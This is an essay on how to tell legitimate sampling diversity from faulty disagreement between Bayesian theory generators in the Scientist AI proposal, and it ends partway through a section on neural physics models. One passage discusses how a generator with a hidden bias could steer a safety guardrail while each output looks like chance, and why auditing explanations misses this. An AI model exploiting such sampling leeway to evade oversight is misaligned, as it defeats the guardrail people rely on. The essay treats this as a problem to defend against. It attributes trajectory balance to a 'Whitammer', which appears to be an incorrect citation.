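# Telling Warranted Diversity from Disagreement Between AI Theory Generators

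## Why sound theory generators give different answers

A theory generator is an AI model that outputs candidate scientific theories at random, each with some probability. Researchers want such models because data rarely single out one explanation. A system that returns only its best guess leaves out the other explanations that fit the data, while a generator can return each of them about as often as the evidence warrants. As a result, one generator run twice on the same data will often return two different theories, and so will two generators built by separate teams, even when neither team made a mistake.

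Sometimes two generators give different answers because one is faulty. It may miss a good theory altogether or return a weak one too often. Someone who sees only one theory from each generator can't tell whether this has happened, because sound generators can also give different answers from the same data. Reading the two theories more closely won't settle the matter, since both may be reasonable and any fault would be in how often a generator returns each theory.

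The question arises with Scientist AI, a design for a system that would explain the world instead of acting in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) puts a theory generator at the core of that design and bases part of its safety case on the generator behaving properly.

### Theories and their probabilities

A theory here is a set of statements that together explain some observations, usually with the causal links among them. For example, rain or a sprinkler could explain wet grass, and each explanation goes with different further facts, such as whether the street is also wet. A causal model expresses a theory in a form that a computer can handle. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a causal model as a set of rules, one for each statement. Each rule specifies the statement's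 direct causes and computes from them, plus some independent randomness, whether the statement is true. In biology, the statements might concern genes. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of the genetic pathways through which a disease progresses, where a theory amounts to a map of which genes act on which.

Many such maps will fit a finite set of experiments. Some of the resulting uncertainty is plain measurement noise, but some of it, as Jain and colleagues stress, comes from having too little data to rule the rivals out. Bayesian statistics deals with that shortage by giving every theory a probability. The *prior* is the probability of the theory before anyone looks at the data. The *likelihood* is the probability that the theory assigns to the data that actually came in. Their product is the theory's *target score*. Divide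 the score by the sum of the scores of all theories, the *normalising constant* Z, and the result is the *posterior*, the probability of the theory given the data:

posterior of T = (prior of T × likelihood of T) / Z

We use an invented example throughout, with four theories, T1 to T4, whose subject does not matter. Their priors follow the rule that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI, which halves a theory's prior for every extra bit needed to write it down.

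| Theory (illustrative) | Prior, relative | Likelihood, relative | Target score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.40 |
| T2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| T3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.20 |
| T4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |

T2 fits the data best, but it ranks below T1 because it is one bit longer. The units are arbitrary, since dividing by Z, which is 20 here, cancels any common factor.

Z is easy to add up for four theories, but realistic problems have far too many. Ten variables already allow about 4 × 10^18 causal graphs without loops, and interesting theories have far more than ten variables. So a researcher can usually score any one theory but can't tell what share of the total that score represents. Most of the technical difficulty in building theory generators comes from not knowing this share.

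Bengio and colleagues picture a large space of theories as a landscape in which each position is a theory and altitude is probability. Similar theories tend to be about equally probable, so the good ones form *peaks* (statisticians call them modes) with low ground between them. Trying a theory reveals the altitude only at that position, so a generator cannot rule out another peak until it has tried every theory. Four theories are too few to form meaningful peaks, but a generator that misses one of the four has the same problem on a small scale.

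Users usually want a theory in order to learn whether some statement is true, such as whether a compound damages the liver or an action will do harm. The relevant quantity is the statement's *marginal*, which is the total probability of all the theories in which it holds. Suppose that, in the illustrative example, an action does harm under T3 and T4 and is harmless under T1 and T2. The marginal probability of harm is then 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, even though the action is harmless under the two most probable theories.

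### The Scientist AI proposal

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a system with two parts. A *world model* generates causal theories to explain the observations, ideally drawing them from the posterior. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over those theories, so its answer is a marginal probability rather than the output of whichever theory was generated first. The system is meant to help human scientists, help build more capable AI systems safely, and serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action when the estimated probability of harm passes a threshold. It would pursue no goals, because Bengio and colleagues worry that AI agents with goals may end up deceiving people or resisting shutdown, and they want a useful system without a motive to do either.

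Bengio and colleagues call this a research plan. They note that researchers have so far tried the inference methods only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for a neural network much smaller than today's leading models to write out. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build the system, has since secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments for the next phase of its work, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

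Bengio and colleagues also changed the design in the 2026 version, which centres on a *Predictor* that takes a question and returns a probability. An *Explainer* samples small sets of unobserved statements that might bear on the question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates how probable those statements are, and the system can average its answer over several such sets. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likens the Predictor to a queryable network of theories and acknowledges that assumptions behind the proposal would benefit from empirical stress-testing. Both versions sample explanations at random, but the 2025 world model should draw whole theories in proportion to their posterior probability, while the Explainer only suggests what to consider. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a device for saving computation, so its raw suggestions need not follow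 the posterior. Comparing generators is therefore most straightforward for the 2025 design and for the small theory generators that already exist.

### How a GFlowNet learns to sample theories

The *GFlowNet* (generative flow network) is the leading method in this line of work for drawing theories in proportion to their posterior when the posterior can't be computed. It builds an object step by step, and training brings its probability of producing each object closer to being proportional to that object's score. To build a causal theory, it might start with an empty graph and add one causal link at a time until it takes a special "stop" action.

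*Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) compares a GFlowNet to water flowing through a network of pipes, from the empty graph to the finished theories. An amount Z enters at the top. If the amount reaching each finished theory equals that theory's target score, and no water is gained or lost at the joints, a molecule following the current reaches each theory with exactly that theory's posterior probability. Training a GFlowNet means learning how the water should divide at each joint.

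In the illustrative example, suppose T1 and T2 share a first building step, and T3 and T4 share a different one. The first branch must carry 8 + 6 = 14 units and the second 4 + 2 = 6, so a correct generator takes the first branch with probability 14/20 = 0.7. It then chooses T1 with probability 8/14. The product is 0.40, which is T1's posterior probability.

Nobody hands these numbers to the network, which has to find them from scores of single theories. The method of Whitammer and colleagues uses a condition that must hold for every complete path from the empty graph to a finished theory:

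Z × (forward probability of the path) = (target score) × (backward probability of the path)

The forward probability is the chance that the generator takes exactly those steps. The backward probability is the chance of retracing them when undoing the finished theory piece by piece. It corrects for the fact that many paths may lead to one theory (adding link 1 and then link 2 gives the same graph as the reverse order). Without this correction, a theory with many paths would be generated too often. Where each theory has only one path, as in the example, the backward probability is 1.

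Training turns the condition into an error, the square of the logarithm of the left side divided by the right. The network samples a path, a scoring function rates the theory at the end, and the training algorithm adjusts the step probabilities to shrink the error. It adjusts Z in the same way, as one more learned number, so nobody has to add up all the scores. Suppose the untrained generator tosses a fair coin at each fork, so every theory has probability 0.25, and its current guess for Z is 20. The left side is then 5 for every theory. For T1 the right side is 8, so the error is about 0.22, and the adjustment makes T1 more likely. For T4 the right side is 2, so the error is about 0.84, and the adjustment makes T4 less likely.

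Whitammer and colleagues prove that if the error is zero on every complete path, the generator samples exactly in proportion to the score. Suppose that training on the illustrative example has settled on T1, T2 and T4 with probabilities 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125, has learned Z = 16, and almost never generates T3. The condition holds for the first three theories, since 16 × 0.50 = 8, 16 × 0.375 = 6 and 16 × 0.125 = 2. The training record therefore shows zero error on every path the generator takes, even though T3, a fifth of the posterior, is missing. The guarantee holds only if training keeps visiting all paths, so practitioners often sample training paths from a flattened version of the generator, which takes unlikely paths more often.

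Older methods have a similar problem. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard family of samplers, moves from one theory to the next by small random changes. Jain and colleagues point out that it can take exponentially longer to move between peaks when they are small and far apart. A GFlowNet can do better because its neural network may learn patterns in the good theories it has seen and use them to guess where others lie, but those guesses can be wrong. A generator's *computational error* is the gap between its distribution and its target that more training or computation could close. This error is distinct from the uncertainty in the posterior, which shrinks only with better data.

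### What one draw from each generator can tell

We can add four generators to the illustrative example. A and B sample the posterior exactly. C is the generator just described, which never proposes T3. D has a subtler error, since it returns all four theories but gives T4 nearly twice its posterior probability.

| Illustrative generator | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (sound) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
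| C (misses T3) | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 |
| D (overweights T4) | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

If we draw one theory from A and one from B, the chance that both are T1 is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. The chances for T2, T3 and T4 are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, so the two theories match with probability 0.30. Two flawless generators therefore return different theories 70 percent of the time. All of that disagreement is *posterior spread*, the variety among samples that the posterior warrants. The *between-generator difference*, the difference between the distributions that two generators sample from, is zero for A and B.

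The same sum for A and C gives disagreement in 67.5 percent of cases, and for A and D in 72 percent.

So C, which cannot produce T3, disagrees with A less often than B does. This is because T3's share of C's output goes to the other theories, mostly T1 and T2, which A returns most often. A broken generator that always returned T1 would match A in 40 percent of draws, compared with 30 percent for B. Frequent agreement is therefore not a reliable sign that both generators in a pair are sound.

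The rates are also far too close for one comparison to distinguish them. If an auditor knows that A is sound and thinks the second machine is equally likely to be B or C, one mismatch lowers the probability that it is C from 50 percent to 49, and one match raises it to 52. If the second machine is equally likely to be B or D instead, a mismatch raises the probability that it is D to 51 percent, and a match lowers it to 48.

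Knowing which theory the second machine returns helps a little more. If it returns T3, it cannot be C. But B returns T3 only one time in five, and any other result raises the probability that the machine is C to just 56 percent. A T4 raises the probability that it is D to 66 percent, but D returns T4 in fewer than one draw in five. The auditor in this example also knows the four distributions in advance, which no real auditor does.

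### Why the difference matters for safety

Bengio and colleagues argue for sampling with an example in which two explanations fit the data equally well, but only one implies that an action is harmful. A system that picks a single explanation may arbitrarily pick the one that doesn't, and confidently report that the action is safe. A system that averages over both reports a substantial probability of harm, though that estimate is only as accurate as the frequencies with which it samples the explanations.

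Return to the illustrative action that does harm according to T3 and T4, and put a guardrail in front of it that blocks anything with a probability of harm above 0.25. Fed by A or B, the guardrail works with the correct figure of 0.30 and blocks the action. Fed by C, it works with 0.125 and lets the action through. (D gives 0.37, which errs on the cautious side here. On a question where T4 was the reassuring theory, D would err the other way.)

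An inspector who read C's output one theory at a time would find nothing wrong. Every theory that C returns is one that A also returns, and each has a respectable posterior probability. About one time in eight, C returns a theory on which the action is harmful, so it doesn't appear to suppress theories that predict harm.

This limits what safeguards based on reading explanations can do. Bengio and colleagues argue that the 2026 design has an advantage here because the Explainer must state its reasoning in natural language, so people can audit it and should be able to see when an explanation involves hidden scheming. That seems right for bad explanations that the Explainer produces, but auditing is much less useful for detecting that a good explanation is missing or appears half as often as it should.

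The bias could also be deliberate. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden process could use any leeway in the system's answers to influence events. Their remedy is a training objective with only one correct solution. But random sampling can hide departures from that solution, because a generator with a hidden preference among plausible theories could act on it while each single output could still be attributed to chance.

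The 2026 safety argument relies on such a thing being hard to sustain. Bengio and colleagues restrict it to harms that need many coordinated underestimates of danger, or very large ones, and argue that training does not favour these because it never rewards an answer for its consequences. They leave out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. A generator like C does not fit neatly into either case. It has no aim, but it errs in the same direction on every question where T3 would have predicted danger, so its mistakes are coordinated by accident. The argument allows for such accidental patterns by requiring that training not concentrate too strongly on dangerous predictors, but the theorem assumes this condition and does not prove it.

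## Deciding whether two generators should agree

A difference between two generators shows a fault only if both should have produced the same distribution. The argument that they should goes like this:

1. Both generators have the same data, the same language for writing theories, the same prior and the same likelihood.
2. These inputs fix a single posterior.
3. The training objective has its minimum at that posterior and nowhere else.
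4. Training has brought both generators to the minimum.
5. So both sample from the same distribution, and any between-generator difference is an error in at least one of them.

That the inputs fix a single posterior follows from its formula, which leaves nothing to choice.

The claim about training needs more support. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues base it on GFlowNets and related methods, whose training error reaches zero only when the network matches the desired distribution. They add that computation is the only limit on how close the network can get, because the network generates its own training examples.

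The 2026 paper turns the claim into a formal requirement (Requirement 3.34). Write P for the posterior, Q for any Predictor and J for the training objective. Bengio and colleagues then require that

J(P) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than P

Q is a list of answers, one probability for each question in a fixed family. Two networks with entirely different weights can therefore both reach the minimum, as long as they give the same answers. Any future implementation must meet this condition, and nobody has yet shown that a full-scale system does.

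The conclusion is useful even when nobody can compute the posterior. In the illustrative example, generator C puts the probability of harm at 0.125 and generator D puts it at 0.37. These figures are 0.245 apart, so at least one generator must be off by 0.12 or more, whatever the correct probability is. The comparison doesn't show which generator is wrong, and it can't detect an error that both share.

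### Questions without a single answer

Bengio and colleagues want a single correct answer so that a hidden process has no leeway to exploit. Election forecasts can leave such leeway, because publishing a forecast may change the result, and several different forecasts might each come true if it were the one published. A system could then steer the election by choosing among them, and checking its accuracy would not expose this because its forecasts would always come true.

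The 2026 paper deals with this by treating publication as an action that has effects. Suppose a system announces a 90 percent chance of a run on a bank. Depositors rush to withdraw, and 90 percent is correct, but if the system had announced 10 percent, they would have stayed calm and 10 percent would have been correct. The probability of a run given either announcement has one correct value, so two flawless Predictors agree on both. The software around the Predictor chooses which figure to announce, and Bengio and colleagues want it to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. Two systems may therefore announce different figures even though their Predictors agree.

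Impossible conditions are a more basic exception. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of X. If X has probability zero, both of those numbers are zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. The same can happen to a whole posterior, for example if an instrument fault produces a reading that all four illustrative theories rule out. Every likelihood is then zero, so every target score and Z are also zero, and two generators could return the four theories in any proportions without either being wrong.

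The 2025 paper's remedy is to make sure questions are consistent. The 2026 paper gives every causal model a prior above zero and guarantees a unique answer only where the condition and the data together have positive probability. This is hard to ensure because one of the 2025 paper's safeguards relies on hypothetical questions. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, it asks the system to assume that its answer will have no influence on the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that if such an assumption flatly contradicts the training data, the answer is again undefined.

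A conditional probability is still uniquely defined when its condition is very improbable, but small errors can change it greatly. If X has probability 0.0002 and X and Y together have probability 0.0001, the probability of Y given X is 0.50. Overestimating the second number by 0.00005 raises the result to 0.75. Two generators may therefore differ widely on questions with far-fetched conditions even if they match closely on ordinary ones.

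### Data, language and prior

Two teams can start from the same documents and end up with different data. In the 2026 design, most documents enter the dataset only as claims someone made, while measurements, executed computations and proven statements enter as facts. If one team files a laboratory result as a measurement and another files it as the laboratory's claim, the second team has to allow for the laboratory being wrong when it computes its posterior.

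The language in which theories are written matters more, because the prior depends on it. Bengio and colleagues set a theory's prior by its length in bits "in some chosen language" and leave the choice open. If two theories fit the data equally well and are both 20 bits long, each gets a posterior probability of 0.50. In a second language, one might take 23 bits while the other still takes 20. Each extra bit halves the prior, so the odds become 8 to 1 in favor of the shorter theory and the probabilities become 0.89 and 0.11, without any new evidence or a mistake in either calculation.

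A one-bit difference in the length of theories can change a decision. Suppose a second language makes T3 and T4, the two illustrative theories that predict harm, one bit longer each. Their target scores fall from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1, and the total falls from 20 to 17. The probability of harm then falls from 0.30 to 3/17, or 0.18, which is below the guardrail's limit of 0.25. A flawless generator using that language would therefore let the action through, as the faulty generator C does.

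The choice of language matters only up to a mathematical limit. Any general-purpose programming language can run a program that translates from any other, so a theory's shortest descriptions in two such languages differ by at most the length of the translator. But a translator may be thousands of bits long, and a difference of only ten bits changes the odds by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues argue that the prior will suppress theories with hidden agendas because ten bits of extra instructions make a theory 1,024 times less probable in advance. Those instructions would take fewer bits, though, in a language with short words for goals and plans.

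Two smaller choices also change the target. The first is whether to count programs separately when they express the same causal model, a possibility the 2026 paper notes. If a language allowed two equally short ways of writing T1, and a generator counted them as separate theories, T1's total share would rise from 0.40 to 0.57. The second is the generator's *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens its distribution. A generator that samples in proportion to the square of the target score returns T1 with probability 0.53 and gives a 0.17 probability of harm. Someone looking for the best theory might want this sharper distribution, but it isn't the posterior.

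### Estimated likelihoods

In the four-theory example, the likelihoods are given. In practice, a theory covers only part of the world, and the probability it assigns to the data depends on everything it leaves out. Summing over all the possibilities for what it leaves out is usually infeasible, so the 2025 paper proposes to let the inference machine estimate the likelihood. The inference machine is a neural network, and two training runs will not produce exactly the same one.

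Small discrepancies matter because they accumulate over observations. Suppose two networks' estimates of a theory's log-likelihood differ by 0.002 per observation, always in the same direction. Over 1,000 observations the difference adds up to 2, which changes the theory's target score by a factor of e², or about 7.4, nearly as large as the effect of the three extra bits.

The estimates are also biased against theories that take a lot of computation to apply. Bengio and colleagues give the example of quantum physics, which in principle covers large molecules but demands more computing power than anyone has. A network with limited computing power will underestimate how well quantum physics explains the data, and the system will favour cruder approximations from chemistry. They regard this as reasonable and expect the choice of theory to depend on the context. Of two generators trained on the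 same data, the one with more computing power could therefore favour a more fundamental theory.

Whether such a difference is an error depends on the target the developers declared. If the target uses the exact likelihood, the difference is computational error, which more computation would reduce. If the target is whatever score a particular network assigns, two generators with separately trained scoring networks have different targets, so both can reach zero training error and still disagree. The uniqueness argument applies without qualification only when both generators use the same scoring network with the same weights, or when the likelihood is exact.

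### Unfinished training

No generator reaches the minimum exactly. The 2026 paper describes training as a random process whose outcome depends on the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Running the same recipe twice gives two Predictors, and both fall somewhat short of the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues assume without proof that the shortfall shrinks with training. They assume that, among the questions that come up in use, the share on which the Predictor misses the posterior by more than a small margin falls towards zero as training continues, and so does the margin. Two well-trained Predictors could still miss badly in opposite directions on rare questions. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring the remaining error to future work.

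If a GFlowNet's training error is small on every path, we can work out how much difference that error allows. Suppose the squared logarithm from the previous section is at most 0.01 for every complete path. The two sides of the balance condition then differ by a factor of at most e^0.1. Summing over the paths to each theory, and then over all theories to bound the error in the learned Z, shows that every theory's probability is within a factor of e^0.2, about 1.22, of its posterior probability. For T1 the range is 0.33 to 0.49, so two generators that both meet this standard can differ by up to 0.16 on T1. The bound is not guaranteed if the error is low only on the paths a generator happens to take, as C shows.

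Real generators will therefore always differ a little. A useful comparison tests whether they differ by more than a *tolerance*, the largest difference that the investigators decide in advance to count as a match.

### Can the same evidence support two distributions?

So far we have assumed that developers choose the prior. Philosophers call the view that the evidence alone dictates the right distribution *uniqueness*, and its denial *permissivism*. If uniqueness were true, developers would have nothing to choose, and a team whose prior differed from the right one would be mistaken.

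In his 2005 paper *Epistemic Permissiveness*, Roger White defended uniqueness, the view that a person's total evidence allows only one rational attitude to any proposition. One of his arguments is that if the evidence allowed someone either to believe a claim or to deny it, weighing the evidence would seem no better than swallowing a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. A generator's answer would be similarly arbitrary if it depended on the random start of its training.

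*On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* reconstructs White's arguments and rejects them. *An Argument For Uniqueness About Evidential Support* (2016) recounts a narrower reply that Thomas Kelly gave in 2013. Kelly holds that White has shown at most that no single person could rationally take either of two views on the same evidence, so two people might still rationally differ. Willard-Kyle (2016), in *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?*, goes further and argues that people with the same evidence can rationally reach contradictory beliefs, partly because people with different interests need not endorse the same hypotheses.

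The dispute is about whether anything besides evidence may shape a rational belief. According to *Uniqueness, Evidence, and Rationality*, defenders of uniqueness must say that whatever determines a person's rational attitudes does so only by determining what evidence they have. A Bayesian prior looks like a counterexample, since it is what a person brings to the evidence. In their draft paper *Plausible Permissivism*, Titelbaum and Kopec describe the prior as a person's evidential standards. In their terms, objective Bayesians think there is only one rational prior, and subjective Bayesians think there are several.

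Titelbaum's argument against the single prior also depends on the choice of language. The invented word "grue" applies to things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Anyone who thinks the observations support the first claim more must already prefer the word "green". That preference can't come from observation, because one needs it to tell what the observations support. A prior based on description length has the same difficulty, because it favours whichever word is basic in the chosen language.

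Some priors are still unreasonable. Titelbaum and Kopec quote the philosopher Patrick Suppes on a man who has bought grapes at the same shop fifteen times and never got rotten ones. Suppes would call it unreasonable for the man to assign a probability of 2/3 to getting rotten grapes next time, but admits he can't say which probability would be best. Similarly, reviewers of a theory generator can reject a prior as absurd without being able to name the correct one.

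Two training runs with the same declared prior and language are like one person forming a view twice, and Kelly's reply does not refute uniqueness in that case. The argument at the start of this section assumes an agreed prior, so a permissivist can accept it. Permissivism matters for comparing generators when separate teams have chosen their own priors. On that view, a difference between their generators may be legitimate, and anyone who calls it an error has to show what is wrong with one of the priors.

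A mild form of permissivism also fits the idea of a tolerance. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that someone could believe the evidence supports a probability of exactly 0.7 and still consider a person rational for settling on a nearby figure, since nobody can judge evidence to many decimal places.

### Whether more data settles the matter

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when different priors stop mattering as data accumulates. QuantEcon's lecture on the theorem, *Merging of Opinions*, describes two observers who watch the same endless stream of data, with different probability distributions P and Q over the whole stream. If every event that has positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P, then the observers' forecasts of everything still to come grow arbitrarily close, with probability 1 according to Q. If the condition holds in both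 directions, both observers can be certain of this in advance. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the condition as a requirement that the observers not be "too opinionated".

Two theory generators meet this condition if their priors give every theory in the same list a probability above zero, because any event that is possible under one prior is then possible under the other. Two languages that express the same theories at different lengths therefore eventually lead to the same forecasts. This guarantee may fail if a theory is missing from one of the languages.

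The 20-bit pair shows how evidence reduces the effect of different priors. The first generator starts with even odds between the two theories, and the second with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the theory that is shorter in its language. Suppose ten new observations are each twice as probable under the other theory. The odds become 1 to 1,024 and 1 to 128, so the generators give the other theory probabilities of 0.999 and 0.992. These probabilities nearly match, although the odds still differ by a factor of eight.

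This works only because the observations distinguish the theories. The theorem is about forecasts of observations, and no amount of data changes the relative odds of two theories that predict exactly the same observations. In that case, the generators would agree on every future measurement and still disagree about the mechanism behind it. The mechanism may be what a scientist wants to know, or what determines whether an untried action is safe.

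The theorem also gives no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that shared evidence can increase disagreement between two rational observers. In one of their examples, the observers agree that a coin is fair but disagree about an unrelated claim G, to which one gives probability 0.1 and the other 0.9. Both therefore give probability 0.5 to the statement that either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and the coin lands tails. The coin then lands heads, which makes the statement equivalent to G. Their probabilities for the statement move to 0.1 and 0.9, although neither observer has reasoned badly.

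Two generators with different priors could do the same after a single new experiment. So sudden disagreement after new data does not by itself mean that one of them has gone wrong, nor does earlier agreement mean that their priors match. Nielsen and Stewart also find that if the condition in the 1962 theorem is loosened slightly, the observers must expect either to agree in the long run or to polarise, so eventual agreement is no longer assured.

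### What to hold equal

The possible reasons two generators differ fall into four groups. These call for different responses, but telling which group applies requires further tests.

| Source of difference | What has happened | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The distributions match, but chance has produced different samples | More samples |
| Different target | The generators have different data, languages, priors, likelihoods or questions | Matching those inputs, or sometimes more data |
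| Computational error | The target is the same, but at least one generator falls short of it | More training or computation |
| Unexplained bias | A consistent difference remains after accounting for the rest | Unknown until someone finds the cause |

Two sound generators can disagree because of sampling noise or because they have different targets. Computational error is a fault, but every generator has some. Unexplained bias would worry someone looking for hidden influence, but no one can claim to have found it without ruling out the other three causes.

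Before calling a difference unwarranted, investigators should check that the following are equal:

- the data, including which items count as facts and which as somebody's claims
- the set of theories, the language that expresses them and the treatment of duplicates
- the prior, which rules out most language models at the start because they have no stated one
- the likelihood, either exact or from one scoring network with fixed weights
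- the sampling temperature, with any flattening used for exploration during training switched off
- the question, which must rest on a condition that has positive probability and make the same assumption about whether anyone will act on the answer
- the standard of training that each run has to meet, with a tolerance fixed before anyone sees the results

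## Choosing which hypotheses to compare

Once two generators share a target, investigators have to decide what to count. Counting whole theories works when there are only four, as in the illustrative example, but in a realistic space two generators may never return the same theory twice.

Suppose a causal theory has 40 doubtful links, each present with posterior probability one half, independently of the others. That gives 2^40, or about a trillion, equally probable theories. If two sound generators return 1,000 theories each, there are a million pairs, and the chance that any pair matches is about one in a million. Two generators with nothing in common would also produce no matches, so the number of matches is almost certainly zero in both cases.

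Individual links are much easier to compare. Each one appears in about half of either generator's theories, and 1,000 theories are enough to measure that share to within a few percentage points. Friedman and Koller (2013), in *Being Bayesian about Network Structure*, make the same argument about gene networks, where researchers may have measured thousands of genes in only a few hundred experiments. Too many networks fit such data for anyone to identify the right one. But a particular link may appear in nearly every network that fits well, in which case the data settle whether it exists.

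### Probabilities for parts of theories

Friedman and Koller call such a part a *feature*. As a formula, its marginal is:

P(feature | data) = sum over all graphs G of P(G | data) × f(G)

Here f(G) is 1 if the graph has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. For an edge, f(G) is 1 when the graph contains an arrow from X to Y, meaning that X directly causes Y. Only tiny problems allow the full sum. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, computed it for five variables, which already meant listing 29,281 graphs. For anything larger they estimate the marginal from samples:

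P(X → Y | data) ≈ (sampled graphs that contain X → Y) / (all sampled graphs)

This estimate needs neither the target scores nor Z, so investigators can apply it to any generator whose output they can read.

An edge represents only a direct effect. If one generator always returns X → M → Y and another always returns X → Y with M unconnected, they agree that X influences Y and disagree only about how. But the marginal of the edge X → Y is 0 for the first generator and 1 for the second, which looks like total disagreement. A *path feature* captures the agreement because it holds whenever some chain of arrows leads from X to Y, so its marginal is 1 for both.

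A *Markov feature* is whether X belongs to the Markov blanket of Y, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others useless for predicting Y. X belongs to it if an arrow joins X and Y in either direction, or if both have arrows to the same third variable. Rain and a sprinkler are an example of the second case because both wet the grass. If you know the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more probable.

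The same definition covers theories in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues attach a true-or-false variable to every statement that asserts a definite property of the world. "Red is the best color" doesn't qualify, but a statement that a named person prefers red does. A theory may leave such a statement open and give it only a probability, say 0.6. It then contributes 0.6 times its own posterior probability to the marginal. Investigators who counted open statements as false would create a spurious difference, because a generator that returns long, detailed theories would get higher marginals than one that returns short ones. (Free text also raises the problem of recognising two wordings of one claim, which the section on language models takes up.)

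### When two theories count as the same

Some theories differ only in notation, such as two programs for the same causal model. Bengio and colleagues note that recognising such pairs can be subtle enough that their system would have to learn to do it. They also mention two models whose causal arrows differ, one computing an object's mass in pounds from its mass in kilograms and the other doing the reverse. No experiment can distinguish these models, because nobody can change an object's mass in kilograms without changing its mass in pounds. Investigators can safely merge such theories by adding their probabilities, but this doesn't remove any extra prior weight from duplicates.

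Other theories make different claims about the world but predict the same observations. Statisticians call a set of causal graphs with this property a *Markov equivalence class*. The smallest example is X → Y and Y → X. Observations can reveal the direction only under further assumptions. Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery*, describe linear models with bell-shaped noise. If the noise is equally large for every variable, enough observations identify the graph, but if its size varies between variables, they generally identify only the class.

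An invented set of medical records shows why the direction still matters.

| 100 patients (illustrative) | Liver damage | No liver damage |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 16 | 34 |
| Don't take the drug | 4 | 46 |

One theory is that the drug damages the liver. Of 100 patients, 50 take the drug and 16 of them develop liver damage, compared with 4 of the 50 who don't take it. Another theory is that liver damage leads people to take the drug. Twenty of the 100 patients develop damage for unrelated reasons and 16 of them take the drug for relief, while 34 of the 80 without damage take it for some other complaint. Both theories reproduce the same four counts exactly, with 16 patients who took the drug and have damage, 34 who only took the drug, 4 who only have damage, and 46 with neither. Their likelihoods are therefore equal, and records of more patients who choose for themselves whether to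 take the drug would never change the odds between the theories.

Suppose doctors give the drug to everyone. If the drug causes the damage, 32 percent of patients will have it. If the damage leads to the drug use, 20 percent still will. A sound generator with equal priors returns each theory half the time, so it puts the probability of damage at 0.26. A generator that always writes "drug causes damage" puts it at 0.32, and one that always writes the reverse puts it at 0.20. All three make the same forecasts about existing practice, but the guardrail from the earlier example, with its limit of 0.25, would allow the drug if it used the last generator's forecast.

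Always writing the same direction is therefore an error in the distribution, even though it may look like a convention. When Deleu and colleagues trained a GFlowNet on measurements of 11 proteins in T-cells, it returned several different graphs from the same equivalence class, so its output preserved some of the uncertainty about direction.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found signs of the same gap between observation and intervention when they ranked methods for sampling causal graphs. They used five variables, five data points and models whose causal direction could not be determined from observations. Three scores based on predicting the effects of interventions ranked the methods in largely the same order, but those rankings did not correlate with a ranking by how well the methods predicted new observations.

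The right standard depends on what users will do with the theories. Investigators can merge observationally equivalent theories when users only need to forecast a system that nobody will disturb, but should keep them separate when users need to choose actions or explain a mechanism. Comparing the generators both ways is often useful, because a difference that disappears after merging must lie within the equivalence classes. Markov features help with this comparison because all graphs in a class share them, while edges and paths can depend on the direction of the arrows. Friedman and Koller also use a stricter path feature that relies on the arrows that point the same way in every graph in the class.

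Merging should happen after sampling, because merging earlier can change the prior. Two variables allow three graphs: no arrow, X → Y and Y → X. An even prior over graphs gives a 2/3 probability that X and Y are linked, while an even prior over classes gives 1/2, because the two linked graphs form one class. Friedman and Koller point out that the usual even prior over graphs favours classes with many members, and that one can argue for the other choice in causal work. Teams that choose different priors have different targets.

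In simulations, where the true graph is known, scoring each generator against that graph doesn't avoid these questions, because a generator can improve its score by moving away from the posterior it is meant to approximate. The posterior covers every graph in the true one's class, so, as *Variational Causal Networks* (2021) notes, even the exact posterior won't necessarily get a perfect score. The problem is worse when data are scarce. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that, with five variables and five data points, the exact posterior scored worse than some of the methods used to approximate it.

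### Do two AI scientists agree?

A physics experiment shows how much the standard of sameness matters. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of a neural network on the same mechanics problems. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights.

The network, called MASS, predicts an object's acceleration from its position x and velocity y. For each physical system it learns a function S(x, y), which assigns a single number to every state of the object. A final layer, shared by all systems, then computes the acceleration as a weighted sum of 172 candidate terms, most of them built from the derivatives of S. A network's theory consists of its functions S and the weights on those terms.

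Physicists already have two theories of this form. The Hamiltonian is kinetic energy plus potential energy, and the Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy. For a weight on a spring, in suitable units, they are

H = y²/2 + x²/2 and L = y²/2 − x²/2

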